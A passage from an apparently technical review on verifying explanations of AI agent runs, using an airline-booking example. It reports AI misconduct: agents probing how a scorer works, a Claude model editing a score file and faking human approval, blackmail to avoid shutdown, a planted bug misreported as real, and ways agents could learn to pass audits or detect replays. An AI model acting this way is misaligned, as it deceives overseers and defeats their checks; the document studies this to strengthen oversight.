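GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

This matters most for findings that something did not happen. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did. Another scan found very little reasoning about hiding from people. A human can check a positive example by reading the passage, but would have to read all the transcripts to confirm that something is absent. METR therefore says that its scans can't rule out clearer cases of deception.

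METR doesn't know why the agents expected the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning. An OpenAI researcher noted that agents had in some cases been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The agreed scope excluded that question, along with how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. More transcripts of the same kind wouldn't show how training produced the behaviour, because each one starts after training.

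## Which checks work without trusting the explainer?

METR's investigators couldn't rule out that their AI analysts had missed something. The airline has the same worry about anything that explains a run, whether the flight agent itself or separate software. Some checks avoid this problem by comparing the explanation with something the explainer can't alter. The easiest of these checks show only that a record is unchanged, while those that test why the agent acted can need hundreds of reruns.

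### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

A *hash chain* ties each entry in a log to the one before it. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, entry n carries the code

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose someone at the airline later changes "basic economy" to "flexible" in the lookup result. The entry no longer matches its code, and giving it a new code breaks the link to the next entry. A verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

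But the airline runs the log, so it could change the entry and recompute every later code. It could also delete the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself valid, so a log that stops just before the booking would pass. The airline can prevent both by regularly sending the latest code and the number of entries to an outside party. Without that, readers still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

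Sealing a log does not reveal events that never reached it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains with outside copies and says that completeness is not one of its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A chained log that the scaffold kept about itself flagged none of them, as expected, because a chain seals whatever it receives. A log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28.

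*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also points out that one authentic log entry for a forbidden action, plus a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, is enough to prove a violation. Proving that there was no violation is harder, because it takes independent records that would have shown one. So a sealed log could prove that the flight agent made a mistake, but not that another agent had behaved well.

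A sealed log also can't show that what the agent told the customer is true, any more than the signed packets described earlier could.

The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers short codes for the data, so the operator can erase a customer's details for privacy without breaking the chain. After that, an auditor could still verify that a lookup took place, but couldn't see that it returned "basic economy".

### Comparing stated facts with the server's data

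Typed claims, the fixed fields described earlier, let software check the content as well. For each field, the server in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* records a match, a soft problem (such as missing policy evidence), a hard contradiction, or "unknown".

The server denies the call if there is any hard contradiction. Otherwise, it sends the call to a person if any result is soft or unknown, or if the tool is high-risk. The server then applies the strictest of this decision, the ordinary access check and its controls on the action's effects. A good explanation therefore can't let the agent do anything it wasn't already allowed to do.

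For an amount of money, the rule is

amount in the action ≤ amount in the claim ≤ amount the user authorised

The flight change costs $50 extra and the customer authorised $100. A claim of "up to $60" passes. "Up to $40" fails because the change costs more than that, and "up to $120" fails because it exceeds what the customer authorised.

The check against the airline's policy returns "unknown" if the server can't retrieve the current fare rules. The booking then goes to a person, and the agent's own claim about the rules isn't accepted as a substitute.

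In the main test, 96 of the 136 scenarios contained a hard contradiction, and the full check denied all 96. A check that accepted any non-empty justification let 62.5% of them through, and one that looked only at the format let through 57.3%. A check that compared the claims with the proposed action, but not with the user's request or the policy, let through 36.5%, because an explanation can accurately describe a wrong action.

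These figures mostly show that the software follows its own rules. The paper acknowledges that the researchers derived the right answers from the same rules the checker applies.

A test with outside material was less impressive. It used 23 proposed actions, 12 of them attacks, adapted from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The full check denied all 12 attacks, but even the weakest version had sent them all to a person for review, because the banking tools counted as high-risk. The full check therefore saved a reviewer some work but didn't stop any attack that would otherwise have gone through without review.

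Models also have to fill in the form correctly. Four models made 96 first attempts with all the necessary facts in the prompt, and 71 led to the decision the rules required. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B were each right all 24 times, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B was right 7 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right whenever it responded, but its provider failed on 8 of its 24 calls. After feedback and a second try, three answers changed from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong, although at least four of those eight were provider failures.

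The code isn't public. The paper discloses that both researchers are affiliated with the company that maintains the software they used for the integration test.

Correct fields don't reveal the agent's reasons, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The flight agent could state the right flight, price and budget and still have picked the 18:00 because it was last in the list. The server's facts can also be wrong. If the airline's database wrongly listed the ticket as flexible, the claim that the change was allowed would pass. The paper also warns that a verified packet may make staff overconfident.

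### Testing the claims in a narrative

Most explanations for people are prose, and software can't compare a sentence directly with a database field. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, turned the prose into predictions that the explained system could contradict. Their method, FAX, uses a language model to explain the decisions of another model, in four steps:

1. The language model drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims.
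2. It notes where the support for each claim came from, and marks claims that rest on its own assumptions or on unreliable tools such as SHAP.
3. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim. A test edits the situation and asks the explained model what it would now do.
4. It labels each tested claim refuted, corroborated or inconclusive, then rewrites the explanation to remove refuted claims and hedge or omit inconclusive ones.

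The main experiment used explanations of programs that play Crafter, an open-world game. According to one draft explanation, a player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. FAX can remove the iron from the situation and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, that refutes the claim.

Kim and colleagues scored each explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it, then running the player to see which came true. Across 41 scenarios, FAX scored 0.46, while the best alternative, a plain display of tool outputs, scored 0.20. The FAX pipeline without the tests scored 0.17, although its text scored 0.99 for fluency.

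Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests gave 0.18. When Kim and colleagues started both methods from identical drafts, FAX beat reflection by 0.22 on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that the gain came from querying the player rather than from rewriting.

The size of the gain is harder to trust, because FAX's tests of claims and the scoring both rely on editing the situation. If an explanation includes the claim "without iron, it would still make the pickaxe", the scorer can reuse that edit for one of its five predictions. Kim and colleagues gave such copied tests less weight in a second experiment, on ordinary prediction tasks, but they don't describe doing this for the game. They do acknowledge that simple claims may get easier tests.

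In that second experiment, FAX scored 0.70, no better than the pipeline without tests (0.71) or a language model with no tools (0.74). The tasks, such as predicting diabetes, were familiar enough that a language model could guess what the explained model would do. FAX also used 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

The flight agent would be harder to explain this way. The Crafter players were small networks that return an action at once for any situation, whereas a language-model agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation. Suppose some fact raises the chance of a booking from 0.4 to 0.9. The fact is clearly an important reason for the booking, but if someone removes it and reruns the agent once, there is a 40% chance that the agent will still book and the claim will look refuted. Each test of such an agent therefore needs several reruns.

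### Replaying a run without changing it

The simplest kind of replay runs the scaffold again but takes the model's replies from the recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) did this for six failures with simulated model replies. The results were identical in all 20 repetitions, as expected, since nothing random was left.

Chronicle's more useful feature is playing back part of a run and executing the rest with new code. The airline could add a fare check to the booking tool, play back the agent's recorded booking call, and see whether the tool now refuses it. This would test the claim that the booking went through because the tool had no check, and would need only one run because the model isn't involved. In all six of Chawla and Koul's cases, such tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code.

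A live rerun calls the model again and may give a different result even when the settings remove all deliberate randomness. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that the number of requests processed together, the hardware and the order of additions can all change the calculation slightly. If two candidate words are nearly tied, a slight change can alter which one the model outputs, and that word affects the rest of the text.

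Differences between repeated runs can be small. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one study in which over 98% of tokens were identical with fixed sampling settings, and another that achieved exact repetition on fixed hardware. But small differences accumulate. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, all the tokens in a 100-token note would match only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

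The world also changes between runs, so the 18:00 flight may be full by tomorrow. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun, where the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, where the experimenter resets a frozen environment each time. Saved tool replies aren't enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may ask for something new, such as flights the next morning, and the replay needs a rule for answering such requests.

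If the agent books the 18:00 flight in 18 of 20 controlled replays, the airline knows the booking wasn't a fluke, but not whether the price, the departure time or the order of the list caused it.

### Changing one thing and rerunning

To test a reason, someone has to change it. For "it was the cheapest", the procedure would be:

1. Choose the step where the reason should matter, which is the booking.
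2. Restore the agent's history and the airline's test database to their state just before that step.
3. Change the price of the 18:00 flight from $290 to $330, in both places.
4. Keep the model version, settings, tools and all other text the same.
5. Let the agent continue, many times.
6. Do the same with the price still at $290, and compare how often it books the 18:00 flight.

It's tempting to skip the sixth step and compare the new runs with the original one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) shows how to do the comparison properly, in a test that replaces an agent's action instead of a fact. It restores the state before step t, substitutes action a′ for the original action aₜ, and lets the same agent carry on. If Y is 1 when the run succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

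ρ(t, a′) = average of Y after a′ − average of Y after aₜ

with five continuations for each average. The second average is a *placebo*, which repeats the original action through the same restoring and restarting.

Suppose the airline replaces the flight agent's search at step 1 with a message declining the change, and all five continuations succeed. In the five placebo runs, the agent searches as before but then declines the change in two. The score is 5/5 − 2/5 = 0.6. Without the placebo runs, the replacement would score 1.0, even though the agent sometimes corrects itself anyway.

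With five continuations, the score moves in steps of 0.2, which is coarse for a single run. The score measures whether a different action would have helped, so it can support the claim that the run went wrong at the search, but not the claim that the agent searched because the customer asked.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related problem. Rerunning an agent from step 1 also redoes every later random choice. An agent that declines half the time at the booking step would then seem sensitive to step 1, even if step 1 didn't matter. A placebo guards against this because both sets of runs include the same later randomness.

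*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies altered replay to agents that search for documents. It deletes each of the ten documents shown at each search step, one at a time, and replays the run from that step after each deletion. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, which is justified only if the agent would have repeated the run exactly with the document in place.

Some methods predict the result of a rerun instead of carrying it out. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and executes the result for programming and arithmetic tasks, but for web browsing it has a language model predict how the altered run would have ended. The airline should treat such a prediction as an opinion about the run, because there is no executed result to check it against.

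When several agents work together, someone can test the effect of a single message by changing it. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a method called C3 holds everything fixed up to one agent's decision, tries alternative messages or actions, and measures the effect on the group's success. If a second agent had checked the fare for the flight agent, C3 could show whether the second agent's report made a difference.

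An earlier section imagined rerunning the agent with the same random draws, to narrow down whether the price mattered in one particular run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to do this. To choose a token, the software draws a random number gᵢ for each candidate i with probability pᵢ, and picks the candidate with the highest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

The airline would have to save these numbers and use them in the rerun. This requires control over the model's sampling, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. Once the new text differs from the original, the saved numbers also apply to different words. Randomness in the environment isn't recorded, so the method has to infer it from the run.

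### Letting a language model question a simulator

In AXIS, a system that Gyevnár and colleagues built for simulated self-driving cars, a language model selects which changes to try. It can add or remove a car, make a car act differently, or query the simulator about what a car was doing at a given moment. It revises its explanation after each answer, for up to ten rounds. On average it stopped after about five.

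In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn, and the second car changes lanes. Without the simulator, a language model produced the explanation that the first car had created space. With the simulator, models could test the scenario without the first car or with the second car kept in its lane, and they produced the correct explanation that the second car had changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

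Gyevnár and colleagues tested five models on ten scenarios. A separate language model rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. It then used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the simulator, then with it.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
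| No explanation | n/a | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation had the best combined score for correctness and user preference, while the model without the simulator produced only one explanation. Picking the best of five scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point raises the average by up to 0.58 without any real improvement, and the gains in the table range from 0.23 to 0.64. However, they report that explanations from intermediate rounds could also beat the baseline.

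The prediction results don't have quite the same problem, because they weren't used in the selection, but they are mixed. The accuracies are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's gain in goal accuracy would be three more correct answers. Next-action accuracy fell for three of the five models. The evaluator predicted slightly less accurately with DeepSeek-R1's explanations than with no explanations.

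AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models reasoned as if everyone drove sensibly, so they never simulated a car behaving irrationally. A language model can't make the simulator return a false result, but the simulator runs only the tests that the language model proposes. If an explainer's tests left out the flight agent's memory, they wouldn't show whether an old note had caused the booking.

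### What a causal check costs

In the invented reruns from an earlier section, the higher price cut the rate of 18:00 bookings from 0.9 to 0.8. With n reruns per condition and booking rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 20 reruns per condition, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/20) ≈ 0.22, more than twice the effect. The table below shows what more precision would cost at 23 cents a run, the rate calculated earlier for o4-mini's airline tasks.

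| Reruns per condition | 95% margin | Cost of both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | $9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | $46 |
| 384 | 0.05 | $177 |

The airline would therefore spend $177 to test one claim about one step of a flight change that cost the customer $50. Rerunning only from the booking step would be cheaper, and testing another claim about that step could reuse the runs that used the original price. Testing three claims would then take four sets of 384 reruns instead of six.

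Reusing the random draws could help more. In the best case, the new price would turn some bookings of the 18:00 flight into something else, but never the reverse. The outcomes would then differ in 10% of pairs, and about 138 pairs would give a margin of error of 0.05.

Large effects are much cheaper to find. If restoring a missing fare rule cut bookings from 90% to 10%, 20 reruns per condition would give an effect of 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.19, for $9. A developer looking for the main cause of a failure can afford that, but an airline can't afford to check every booking for weak influences, which take hundreds of reruns to measure.

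### Auditing only some claims

The obvious response is to check a random sample and hope that the possibility of a check keeps agents accurate the rest of the time. Bańka and Chudziak model when this should work. An agent gains V if it gets a bad proposal approved and loses L if an audit catches it. If the probability of being caught is p, and a false explanation costs as much to write as a true one, lying doesn't pay when

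p ≥ V / (V + L)

In their simulated trades, the trader normally had V = 1 and L = 2, so p had to be at least 1/3 to deter lying. A "temptation" setting with V = 2 and L = 1 raised the minimum to 2/3. When they compared these settings, the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, so p couldn't exceed 0.3 in either. Under the model, lying should therefore have benefited the trader in both settings. Yet only 0.2% of approved proposals broke the rules in the normal setting, and 0.4% in the temptation setting.

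Bańka and Chudziak see this as a sign that audits deter deception, but the inequality suggests another explanation, that GPT-4.1, the model playing the trader, mostly didn't try to exploit the audits. Under the normal rewards, bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits. Each trade was also a separate game, so no trader could learn from being caught.

They also found that checking one random claim per audit was about as safe as checking all four. But the single checks never found a problem, while 26% of full audits did. If each of those problems had been one false claim out of four, single checks should have found one about 6.5% of the time. Perhaps many problems showed up only when the auditor compared two claims. In that case, checking claims one at a time would miss them no matter how many the auditor checked.

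Suppose the airline audits 30% of the flight agent's bookings and checks one of three claims each time. A lie about whether the change is permitted has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be nine times the gain to deter it. It isn't clear what a penalty means for a deployed agent, which has no money to lose. Its instructions could mention a penalty, or its developer could use failed audits in training.

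The airline can compare every booking with the fare rules and rerun only a random sample. In a small test on one computer, the full comparison in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* took under 0.33 milliseconds in 95% of cases. If 5% of the airline's bookings have seriously misleading explanations, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Rerunning the sample would then reveal the problem, if reruns can detect it, but wouldn't show which of the other bookings are affected.

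### If agents learn to pass the checks

None of these experiments trained an agent to pass the check it would face, so what follows is mostly reasoning rather than experimental results. Rewarding an agent for passing a check encourages it to find the easiest way to pass, which may not be to explain itself better.

The easiest way to evade a check on typed claims is to claim less. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a trader under temptation can narrow its claims to avoid detectable inconsistencies. The flight agent could put only the price in the checked fields and leave "permitted" in the free text. Requiring a field for the fare rule would prevent that particular omission.

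Narrative tests have a similar weakness, because no test could refute a claim as vague as "The agent considered the customer's needs." FAX kept its explanations about as informative as those of the untested pipeline, but nobody had trained it to get claims past the tests. A developer who trained an agent to do that would also have to reward coverage, or the agent might learn to write explanations that contain nothing to check.

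*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* warns that an agent could use precise reasons for refusal to work out what the checker accepts. It recommends giving the agent less detailed reasons than the auditor sees.

A plausible explanation alone is less likely to pass altered replay, because the test checks what the agent does. Training on altered replays might even make the explanations true. If the developer rewards the agent for saying "cheapest" and then switching flights as the prices change, it may learn to compare prices. But it may instead learn to recognise replays, perhaps from an old date or a database that never changes, and act on its stated reasons only there. METR's investigation gives some grounds for concern, since those agents put a lot of effort into finding out how their scorer worked.

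The developer can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. For example, the developer could train the agent on checks that change prices and hold back checks that change the order of the search results. If the agent's explanations pass the price checks far more often than the held-back ones, it has probably learned to pass the checks used in training rather than to explain its runs faithfully.

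## Can explanations of a model's internals be joined to explanations of an agent's behaviour?

The checks described so far all work from outside the model. They can show that a fact changed what the agent did, but not whether the model internally represented the basic-economy rule when it booked. Answering that question requires examining the model's activations, and a good answer must also connect those activations to the rest of the run.

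A *model-level explanation* describes one *forward pass*, the computation that takes a model from its input to a single output token. It does so in terms of input tokens, activations and features (patterns in the activations that stand for something). An *agent-level explanation* describes the whole run in terms of goals, plans, tool calls and results. If the flight agent writes 300 tokens over its four steps, the run contains 300 forward passes. The agent-level explanation also needs facts that studying the model's weights could not reveal, such as that the booking tool has no fare check or that the scaffold had cut the policy short.

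### Scoring one step against its alternatives

The simplest way to join them is to apply attribution to one step at a time and compare the action with something else the agent could have done. For an item i in the prompt, an action a and an alternative a′, one suitable score is

φᵢ(a, a′) = log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] − log [P(a | s∖i) / P(a′ | s∖i)]

where s is the full prompt and s∖i is the prompt without the item. Suppose the probabilities at the booking step were:

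| Prompt | Books 18:00 | Books 15:00 | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Without the prices | 0.720 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Without the fare class | 0.936 | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Removing the fare class barely changes the probability of booking the 18:00 flight, so an ordinary attribution would score it near zero. But its score for booking against declining is log(18/78) ≈ −1.5, which means that the fare class reduced the odds of booking relative to declining by a factor of more than four, though not by enough to prevent the booking. The prices strongly affect the choice between the two flights but not the choice between booking and declining. The developer would learn that the model did respond to the fare class if someone had listed "decline" as an alternative.

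A second set of scores could cover the decision to search at step 1. But multiplying the two sets would be a mistake, because removing something at step 1 changes the prompt at step 2.

Chaduvula and colleagues list how other methods would have to be extended to explain agents. Probes would have to cover goals, constraints and the intention to use a tool, and studies of a model's circuits would have to include its interactions with memory, retrieval and tools. Their own experiments did not examine model internals.

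### Reading the model at the moment of a tool call

Several studies from 2026 do look inside the model when an agent chooses a tool. Many use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and b so that another layer can reconstruct x from z while few features are active.

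*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes on such features in GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probes recovered two signals from held-out agent runs, one for whether the step needed a tool and another for how risky the tool call was. The tool-need signal worked best for catching omissions, where the model's features seem to indicate that it needs a tool but it doesn't call one. The risk signal needed more care when the tools and their risk categories changed, which would matter to an airline with its own booking tools.

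Removing the relevant features changed the probes' readings, but the paper states that this doesn't establish that the features control the agent's tool calls. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed tool decisions by altering activations, but their method doesn't identify a single moment of decision.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) copies activations between runs and checks what changes. This separates three things that are easy to confuse when using a probe: information about the request, the signal that causes a call, and later activity that helps the model write the call out. A probe that detects this later activity would predict bookings very well but explain almost nothing about why the agent makes them.

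It also helps to define the behaviour before looking for features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) identifies events in recordings of robots' behaviour, without using the features, and then scores each feature against those events. The airline could do the same with the event "booked against the policy". It would have to guard against chance matches, since a dictionary of 262,000 features would produce about 13,000 at the usual 0.05 significance threshold even if no feature was related to the event.

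### When does a simple account match the network?

Getting from "this feature was active" to "the agent knew the ticket couldn't be changed" requires a rule for when the second statement is a fair summary of the activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides such a rule.

Let L be the detailed causal model, here the network with all its activations, and let H be the simple account. Solve(L) gives the values that everything in L takes when it runs. For an intervention i on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the simple account, and α translates the network's values into the account's terms. (Geiger and colleagues write τ for this translation.) The account is exactly right if, for every intervention it covers,

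α(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Researchers intervene in the network, let it finish and translate the result into the terms of the simple account. They must get the same result if they instead translate the intervention first and then run the simple account.

One explanation of the flight run was that the model had registered the rule but the customer's request outweighed it. As a simple account, this might be:

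- The ticket is *barred* if it is basic economy and the rule is in the prompt.
- The agent declines if the ticket is barred and the customer has added "if my ticket allows it". Otherwise it books.

The customer in the flight run added no such condition, so the account correctly gives "book".

Now suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of activations, just before the agent acts, stands for "barred". They can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies those activations from one run into another:

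1. The source is the flight run, where the ticket is barred.
2. The base is a run with a flexible ticket, in which the customer does add the condition. Left alone, the agent books.
3. The researchers copy the activations from the source into the base, let the network continue, and record whether it books or declines.
4. In the simple account, they set "barred" to yes and keep the customer's condition. The account gives "decline".

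If the network also declines, the two routes agree. That would be good evidence that the flight agent's model held the ban in a usable form when it booked, which nobody could learn from the trace. If the network books, either the account is wrong or the researchers chose the wrong activations.

One match isn't enough to show that the account fits the network. The account has three yes-or-no inputs (fare class, rule and condition), so there are eight possible prompts and 64 pairs of base and source. The share of pairs on which the network and the account agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy of 100% means the account is an exact abstraction of the network, and anything lower means it is an approximate one, which is the realistic aim for large models.

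A high percentage can still mislead. A network could behave as the account says on all eight ordinary prompts even if copying the chosen activations never changes its decision. Under the account, the swap should change the decision in only 12 of the 64 pairs, so the network would still agree with the account on the other 52, an accuracy of 81%, while scoring zero on the 12 that test the claim. The definition lets researchers choose how to weight the interventions, so anyone who reports such an accuracy should also report it for the pairs where the swap should change the decision.

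Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network that checks whether two pairs of shapes are the same kind, either both matching or both mismatched. They set the network's weights by hand so that it follows a simple algorithm, and it passes every test. The method is much harder to apply to a language model choosing a tool. Their definition also doesn't cover probability, but an agent samples its words, so the airline would have to compare probabilities or average over reruns.

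The definition doesn't limit L to the inside of a network. One of their examples compresses all the passes of a sorting algorithm into a single sorted list. So in principle, L could include the scaffold, the tools and the airline's database as well as the activations, and H could run from "the rule reached the model" to "the airline has an invalid booking". Some interventions would be ordinary replays and others would swap activations. This seems the most promising way to join the two levels, because a single test would apply to both, but their examples don't include an agent with tools.

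### Words the model was poised to use

The most detailed evidence from model internals about agents' actions comes from studies of Anthropic's Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

The lens estimates how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

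J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model could output in general from what it is about to output in the current prompt.

Some of the readouts come from agent runs in the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one run, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another, the model had a subagent approve its action and passed this off as human approval. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared while the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" appeared as it took the action.

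These readouts attach an internal state to a specific step, as a joined explanation requires, but they are selected cases and easy to misread. In one, a model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value. The lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call, before the incorrect output had come back. The paper attributes this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so it would have been a mistake to record "hiding" as the motive for that step.

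The intervention results are stronger. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs. The runs came from only six prompts, and the researchers chose the words from readouts on those same prompts.

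Another experiment tested how honestly agents report on their own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write progress summaries for 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. The summaries were scored for dishonesty from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the planted bug as real). Training the model to reflect on ethical principles when asked cut the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the trained model's internal directions for 176 ethics-related words raised its score to 0.22, while doing the same to the untrained model left its score at 0.25. This is fairly direct evidence that concepts inside a model affect how honestly it explains a run.

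The lens returns what the paper calls a "bag of concepts", without the relations between them, so it doesn't produce explanations by itself. If "forbidden", "cheaper" and "customer" appeared while the flight agent was booking, the airline couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the rule against the request or merely represented both. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

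A word's absence from the readout is even weaker evidence than its presence. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's reasoning passes through these representations, and the representations have limited capacity. When a model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at any given point. "Basic economy" could therefore disappear from the readout between the lookup and the booking and still influence the model, because the words remain in its prompt.

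### The case for explaining the whole system

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, a review mostly from the Vector Institute, doubt that better explanations of components will ever combine into an explanation of a whole system. First, explanations of different components use different units, so nobody can directly compare a heat map of an image with a log of tool calls. Second, an error at one step can affect later ones. A misreading, for example, can limit the reasoning two steps later and cause a visible failure several steps after that. Third, a system that serves many users at once produces thousands of overlapping component explanations, so it is hard even to find the ones for a failed request.

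They also argue that SHAP can't divide credit among an agent's components, because most of the combinations it has to evaluate are meaningless. For example, an agent without perception has nothing to reason about. This is right in practice, although the scores can still be defined. If the system succeeds only when all n components are present and otherwise scores zero, each component gets exactly 1/n. With four components, each gets 0.25 in every run, which doesn't help to find a fault. Replacing components with better versions, such as a booking tool that checks fares, gives combinations that do make sense.

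The argument about travelling errors is the strongest. In the version of the flight run where the agent used the short view of the reservation, every step had a correct explanation, but the failure had none because the link between the short view and the booking was missing. Zhu and colleagues go further and say that system-level behaviour can't be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations. That is true of a bare sum, but it doesn't follow that explanations of the components and the links between them would also fail, and the paper has no experiments that test this.

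Their proposals include open-source tools that trace causes over time, benchmarks with planted faults, and transparency rules for sequences of decisions. They also want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent a model's internals. The benchmarks with planted faults would be very useful. Dropping accuracy as a criterion would be a mistake, because unfaithful explanations can also help their users, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example showed.

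### Several levels from one log

Researchers already produce explanations at several levels for an older kind of agent, the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. BDI agents are programs with explicit beliefs, goals, and intentions they have committed to. In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) generate more than one explanation from a single log of agents written in the Jason language.

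The lowest level, for developers, describes events much as the log records them, such as "belief removed", "belief added" and "plan selected". Rules then translate patterns of these events into a second level, for designers. Removing one belief and adding another becomes "I update the belief", while selecting a plan and creating an intention becomes a statement that the agent has committed to a desire. A third level, for end users, would describe the same run in terms of what the system is for.

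A later version, *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025), lets users pick an event and ask why it happened. The answer consists of the earlier events that caused it. By design, the framework has no general definition of causality, and each level specifies its own causal links. The prototype stops at the designers' level because the end users' level needs application knowledge that the log doesn't contain.

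This works because the concepts are in the program. "Belief added" in a Jason agent's log means that the program has added an item to a list it uses to choose a plan. In the flight agent's log, "basic economy" is text that the scaffold has added to a prompt, and translating it into "the agent believes the ticket is basic economy" is a guess about the model. An activation swap could justify the translation, so the airline could use the BDI templates and fill in "believes" only where such a test had succeeded.

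### What stands in the way

The most practical obstacle is access to the model's activations. An airline that rents a model can't read them, and Anthropic's results come from a developer studying its own models. Outsiders can study open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks through a small reproduction of the lens on one. But findings about an open model may not hold for the model that made the airline's booking. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs agents' transcripts through a separate language model and uses that model's features as tags. This method doesn't need the agent's activations, but it describes only the text the agent wrote, not the computation that produced it.

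Another obstacle is that several accounts may fit equally well. In the swap test, "the ticket is barred" and "the airline will refuse this customer" have the same value in all eight prompts, so no swap among those prompts can distinguish them. The researchers would need another prompt, such as one where the airline refuses because the flight is full. The lens has a related problem because there are more word directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be broken down in many ways.

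A feature's meaning may also change between steps. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares what activates a feature with what the feature does to the output, and classes the two as equivalent, shifted or broken apart. For most of the features it could describe reliably at both ends, the two were not equivalent. The paper doesn't follow features through an agent's run, but a feature labelled by what activates it, such as text about fare rules, might have one effect while the model reads a policy and another while it writes a booking, so the label needs testing at the step where the explanation uses it.

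Finally, there is no agreed rule for what to do when the two kinds of explanation conflict. Zhu and colleagues call for ways to translate between types of explanation but don't supply one. Many conflicts turn out to be only apparent:

| Finding inside the model | Finding about the run | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects "barred" | Changing the fare class doesn't affect the booking | The model encodes the fact without acting on it | Swap the activations |
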